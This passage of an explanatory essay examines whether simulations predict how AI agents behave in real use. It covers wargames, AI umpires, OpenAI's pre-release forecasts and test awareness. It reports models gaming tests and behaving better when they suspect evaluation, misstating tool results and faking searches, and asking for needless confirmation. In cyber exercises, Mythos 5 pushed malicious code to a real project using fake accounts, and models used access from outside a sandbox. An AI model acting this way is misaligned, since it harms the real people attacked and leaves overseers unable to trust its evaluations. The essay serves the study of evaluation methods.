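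Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is thin because they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost. Even with the notes on de-escalation, Mistral's countries ended the 14 days with an average score of 6.5, compared with 11.1 under the original instructions.

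For forecasting, the size of the effect matters more than its direction. One sentence about what to write in private notes cut the score by more than half, so a simulation of this kind predicts, at most, what a model will do with a particular set of instructions and settings. A ministry or company that plans to give its agents different instructions has to run the simulation again with those.

### Copies of one model

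In each of Rivera and colleagues' runs, a single model played all eight countries, but a model's behaviour towards its own copies can be a poor guide to what happens when it interacts with a different model.

In Payne's alliance scenario, a game between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it might use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base and ended after 19 turns. Each result comes from one game, but a tester who had used only copies would have had no warning of the nuclear attack.

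A simple trading game shows why simulations that use copies of one agent can hide a weakness. Suppose two companies' agents trade for ten rounds, and in each round each agent either delivers the goods it promised or keeps them. If both deliver, each earns 3 points. If both keep their goods, each earns 1. If only one delivers, it earns nothing and the other earns 5. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation.

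One agent always delivers. Another delivers in the first round and then does whatever its partner did in the previous round. Each earns 30 points against a copy of itself, so testing them against copies doesn't reveal the difference. Against a partner that never delivers, the first agent earns nothing in ten rounds, while the second earns nothing in the first round and 9 points over the other nine.

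Real models differ in a similar way. In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Payne reports that OpenAI's models cooperated so readily that they did disastrously among hostile players. By his account, Google's Gemini exploited partners who cooperated too easily and retaliated against those who did not, while Anthropic's Claude adapted flexibly. Payne sees the same tendencies in the nuclear games, though those used a later generation of models. GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline fits this pattern less well.

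Copies of an agent are the right opponents in a test if the agent will mostly meet copies when it is deployed, as might happen when two companies buy the same product. Otherwise the organiser needs a mixture of models that resembles the one the agent will face. Suppose 30% of an agent's trading partners never deliver and the rest are copies of it. An agent that always delivers would then average 21 points over ten rounds, compared with 30 in a test against copies alone.

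Copies of a model also share its habits. If the model tends to read a naval exercise as a threat, all eight countries will read it that way, and an arms race among them results from that shared habit. The organiser would learn more by replacing some of the copies with other models than by adding a ninth country.

### A language model as umpire

A model can influence a simulation without being one of its agents. In Rivera and colleagues' simulation, each action changed the countries' military and economic figures by fixed amounts, but GPT-3.5 wrote the daily account of the consequences, which every country's agent then received. The researchers chose GPT-3.5 because it was cheap and did not expect the choice to affect the results much.

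In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much an AI umpire's rulings can vary. The test used 378 actions from nine games about an investigation into AI agents that had broken into a company's servers. The players followed a script. For each action, the player stated the chance of success and the umpire turned this into a target number. The action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die, plus or minus an adjustment, reached the target. Epstein kept the original die rolls and had different umpires rule on the same actions.

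In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll got a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro set its own target, it chose 12 and added no bonus, so the same roll failed.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 acted as umpires, running the same model a second time changed some of the outcomes. The share was 3–6% when the umpire could only adjust the rulebook's target (semi-rigid adjudication) and 14–16% under free adjudication. Replacing one model with the other added only about three percentage points, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that. Most of the apparent disagreement between the two models under free adjudication was therefore random variation between runs.

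Each game contained 42 rulings. If each has a 15% chance of changing when the same umpire rules on the game again, about six will change. If the changes are independent, the chance that all 42 stay the same is 0.85⁴², or about 0.1%. Epstein's scripted players could not react to a changed ruling. In a live simulation, the agents would respond to the first changed ruling, which could change everything after it.

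A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the total number of successes rose by only eight. Checking whether an umpire is too generous would therefore not reveal the problem. How much the models disagreed did not show which rulings were likely to change, and none of the panel's 1,511 individual rulings had a confidence low enough to count as "not sure".

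Some conclusions changed less than others when the umpire was changed. One of the exercise's published findings, that a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work, depended on only 15 rulings. When Epstein ran four of the umpires again, the number of games in which this happened changed for all four. Another finding depended on 190 rulings and changed in only one game, on one of the repeat runs. Organisers can make the same check by counting the rulings behind each conclusion and running the umpire twice.

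Epstein's experiment measures consistency and can't show which rulings were right, because the exercise had no correct answers. A fixed formula like Payne's gives the same ruling every time, but it can be consistently wrong, as the US Army's casualty table was in 1991.

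## Whether AI agents behave in use as they do in simulation

A simulation can mispredict how AI agents behave even when it uses the real systems, because released agents meet customers, software and requests that the simulation did not include. Measuring predictive validity requires forecasting how often an agent will do something, then comparing the forecast with how often the agent does it after release. OpenAI published a comparison of this kind in July 2026.

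### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often GPT-5.4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, would misbehave in each of 20 ways. They worked in five steps:

1. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, and removed details that could identify the users.
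2. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages.
3. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply.
4. Another model, acting as a grader, checked each reply for misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given problem became the forecast.
5. After OpenAI had released GPT-5.4, the same grader checked about 700,000 real conversations from two weeks in March 2026.

The table gives seven of the 20 results, including the best and the worst forecast, as rates per 100,000 replies.

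| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
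| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts were accurate, such as the one that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sharply, but it tripled, so the forecast was about 21 times too low.

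The method was better at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Across three releases and nine kinds of forbidden content, there were 13 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremist content, which they never triggered in any model, so they gave no direction to compare.

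The simulation's overall score was no better than that of a simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simpler forecast was closer on nine of the 20 behaviours. The simulation was closer on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, but a forecaster doesn't know beforehand which rates will change. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates across three releases, measured on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 gives a correlation of about 0.87.

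The forecasts in the table also came after the release. The team registered a first set on 6 March, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. That set did no better than assuming no change, and its advantage over the difficult prompts could have been luck. The team then made the simulation more realistic and finalised new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. This protects against choosing forecasts to fit the results, but a company deciding whether to release the model would have had only the first set.

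Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but any misbehaviour the grader can't recognise is missing from both counts.

### Different tools, instructions and models

To find out why some forecasts were so far off, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was the software it used to generate the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. It has since fixed this.

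Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots, because an agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task and change files as it goes. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A language model judge then compared one real and one simulated continuation of each session. At first, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services.

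A simulation that a judge mistakes for real use may still forecast badly, just as a realistic wargame can. Better evidence is that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own past coding sessions in this environment, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the originals. Forecasting a new model is still harder, because it may use the tools in ways that the old sessions never recorded.

The rates of misbehaviour also varied from week to week within a single release, and for a typical behaviour this variation was larger than the change from one release to the next. Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI updated ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation.

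Customers may not be talking to the model that researchers simulated. Anthropic sells one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which differ in their safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When Fable's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If two drug companies' agents negotiated a research contract using Fable 5.2, an older model might write the most sensitive messages, whereas in a simulation without the safeguards one model would write them all.

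OpenAI's method also needs realistic past conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had with much older models in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data, but they were still informative. Companies whose agents are about to trade with one another for the first time may not have even an outdated collection.

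### Measuring test awareness

An AI system may also behave differently in a simulation because it recognises the simulation as a test. Williams and colleagues measured this test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real conversations | Tests for scheming and cheating |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model reads the transcript and classes it as a test | 5.4% | 99–100% |
| The model states in its reasoning that it is in a test of its conduct | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
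| The model reasons about how its overseers will judge it | 0.12% | 62–76% |

The first measure shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it considered this while working. The separate copy also recognised nearly all tests of ordinary skills such as mathematics, often from obvious signs like exam-style questions. In the simulated ChatGPT conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, which is a strong argument for starting simulations from real conversations. An invented scenario such as Payne's nuclear crisis is presumably much easier to recognise as a test.

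Anthropic uses a measure that doesn't depend on what a model writes. An investigating model examines the tested model's internal activity, and a judge scores the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the awareness appears to have shaped a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, according to a forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

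*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a much higher figure. It reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. The two figures are compatible, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic accepts that the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also warns that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

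*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

### When recognising a test changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still do what it would have done anyway, as Kerr and colleagues' mock jurors seem to have done. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to point out that it may be in a test, but encourages it to act as if the consequences may be real.

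We can't work out how wrong test results are from the share of tests that a model recognises. Suppose an agent breaks 10% of its agreements when it thinks they are real and none when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises 96% of tests, it will break only 0.4% of agreements in testing. If it also mistakes 5% of real deals for tests, it will break 9.5% in real use, about 24 times as many. But if recognising a test makes no difference to the agent, it will break 10% in both testing and real use, even though it still recognises 96% of tests. cheema complains that Anthropic has published little or nothing about the size or direction of this effect in Mythos 5.2.

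*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether telling models about a test changes their behaviour. The models worked on a task designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without this sentence and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Telling a model about a test may therefore have a large effect on one version and hardly any on the version before.

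The experiment covered one task and one very obvious hint, and peralice calls the results tentative. It also did not compare a test with real use, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected it was being tested even without the sentence. If so, it might cheat more than 34% of the time when it believes a task is real.

### Models that treated real people as simulated

Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In a 2026 exercise, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case,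 it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI's researchers then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The least involved players in Geller's role-play of the Milgram experiment may have obeyed the most for a similar reason. Test awareness can therefore make a model behave better than usual if it thinks someone is checking its honesty, or worse if it thinks its victims don't exist.

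But the belief that the situation was simulated may have been more of an excuse than a cause. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated. The incident supports this advice because the same reasoning had accompanied attacks on real people.

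The rebuilt exercise shows that a simulation can reproduce what an agent did on the real internet. It doesn't show that anyone would have predicted the behaviour, because the researchers already knew what to look for. Anthropic's assessment suggests that earlier tests had not prepared it for such incidents. The company's *System Card* (2026) for the next version of the model rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

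Four of those incidents happened by accident. An outside company built tests whose instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected Claude to the open internet. Claude models then broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, according to its 2026 paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

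A useful rate for such break-ins would count only the runs in which the model had both the means and a reason to break in. The figure of about one in 120 million runs does not do this, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no way to reach a real system, and only 9.2 million contained enough signs of internet access for closer review. The nine in 43 from AISI's exercise comes closer. It suggests a true rate of roughly 11% to 35%, but only for that exercise and a model without its usual safeguards, so it is not an estimate for the released product.

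Later models have behaved better in tests, but it is unclear why. Anthropic tested its models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, that it had deliberately weakened. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also suspects more often that it is being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). These explanations could both be true. Giving old and new models the same tasks, in versions ranging from an obvious test to a close copy of real work, could help separate them. If the improvement came from training, it should be about as large in the most realistic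 version as in the least.

### From one agent to several

None of this evidence directly measures how AI agents treat one another. OpenAI's forecasts concern one model talking to one person, and the incident reports describe attacks on people and organisations. The forecasts also cover only the next reply. Williams and colleagues found little benefit from simulating more of a conversation, but that finding may not hold for two agents negotiating, because each responds to the other's mistakes.

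Small errors can also add up over a long exchange. Suppose a simulation finds that 0.5% of an agent's messages contain a threat, when the true figure in use is 1%. If each negotiation has 40 messages, the simulated rate implies that about 18% of negotiations will include at least one threat, when the true share would be about 33%. If the other side's agent tends to answer threats with threats, the error in the share of talks that break down could be much larger or smaller, depending on how that agent responds to the first threat.

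Two companies whose agents already trade with each other could test with little effort whether the agents behave in use as they do in simulation. They could simulate the next month's deals with a new model, record the share expected to fail, and then compare it with the share that actually fail. As with GPT-5.4, they should also check whether the simulation was more accurate than assuming that the failure rate would stay the same as last month's.

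### Behaviour too rare to appear

A behaviour may also appear in use but not in simulation because it is rare. By the formula used for the Tern Bank sessions, if 1,000 independent runs produce no cases of a behaviour, the upper limit on its true rate is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company whose agents make 100,000 deals a month would see about 300 cases a month.

When there are many runs, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. With only ten runs, the exact limit is about 26%.

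The calculation requires independent runs, and many simulations have far fewer than they appear to. Payne's models made no concessions in about 650 decisions. If every decision were independent, the upper limit on the concession rate would be about 0.5%, but the decisions came from 21 games. If we count whole games instead, up to about 13% of games could contain a concession.

Running one scenario repeatedly also reveals little about other scenarios. Suppose an agent always breaks an agreement in 1% of the situations it will meet and never does in the rest. A tester who picks one situation at random and runs it 1,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing no broken agreements, while running 1,000 randomly chosen situations once each would almost certainly reveal at least one.

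Even OpenAI's large samples can miss very rare failures. In about 700,000 conversations, a new kind of misbehaviour that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies should appear about 20 times, and the team assumed that its audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4. But a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

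Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then adjusting the estimate to account for this. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is risky, and the model misbehaves in 2% of those and never in the others. The overall rate is 2 in 100,000, and a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain no misbehaviour about 82% of the time. A sample of 10,000 risky conversations would contain about 200 cases. Dividing the 2% rate by 1,000 then gives the overall rate.

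This works only if the researchers know which conversations are risky and how common they are. If a new model has a tool that its predecessor lacked, the old conversations may contain no situation in which the new model would misuse that tool, and sampling more of them would not help.
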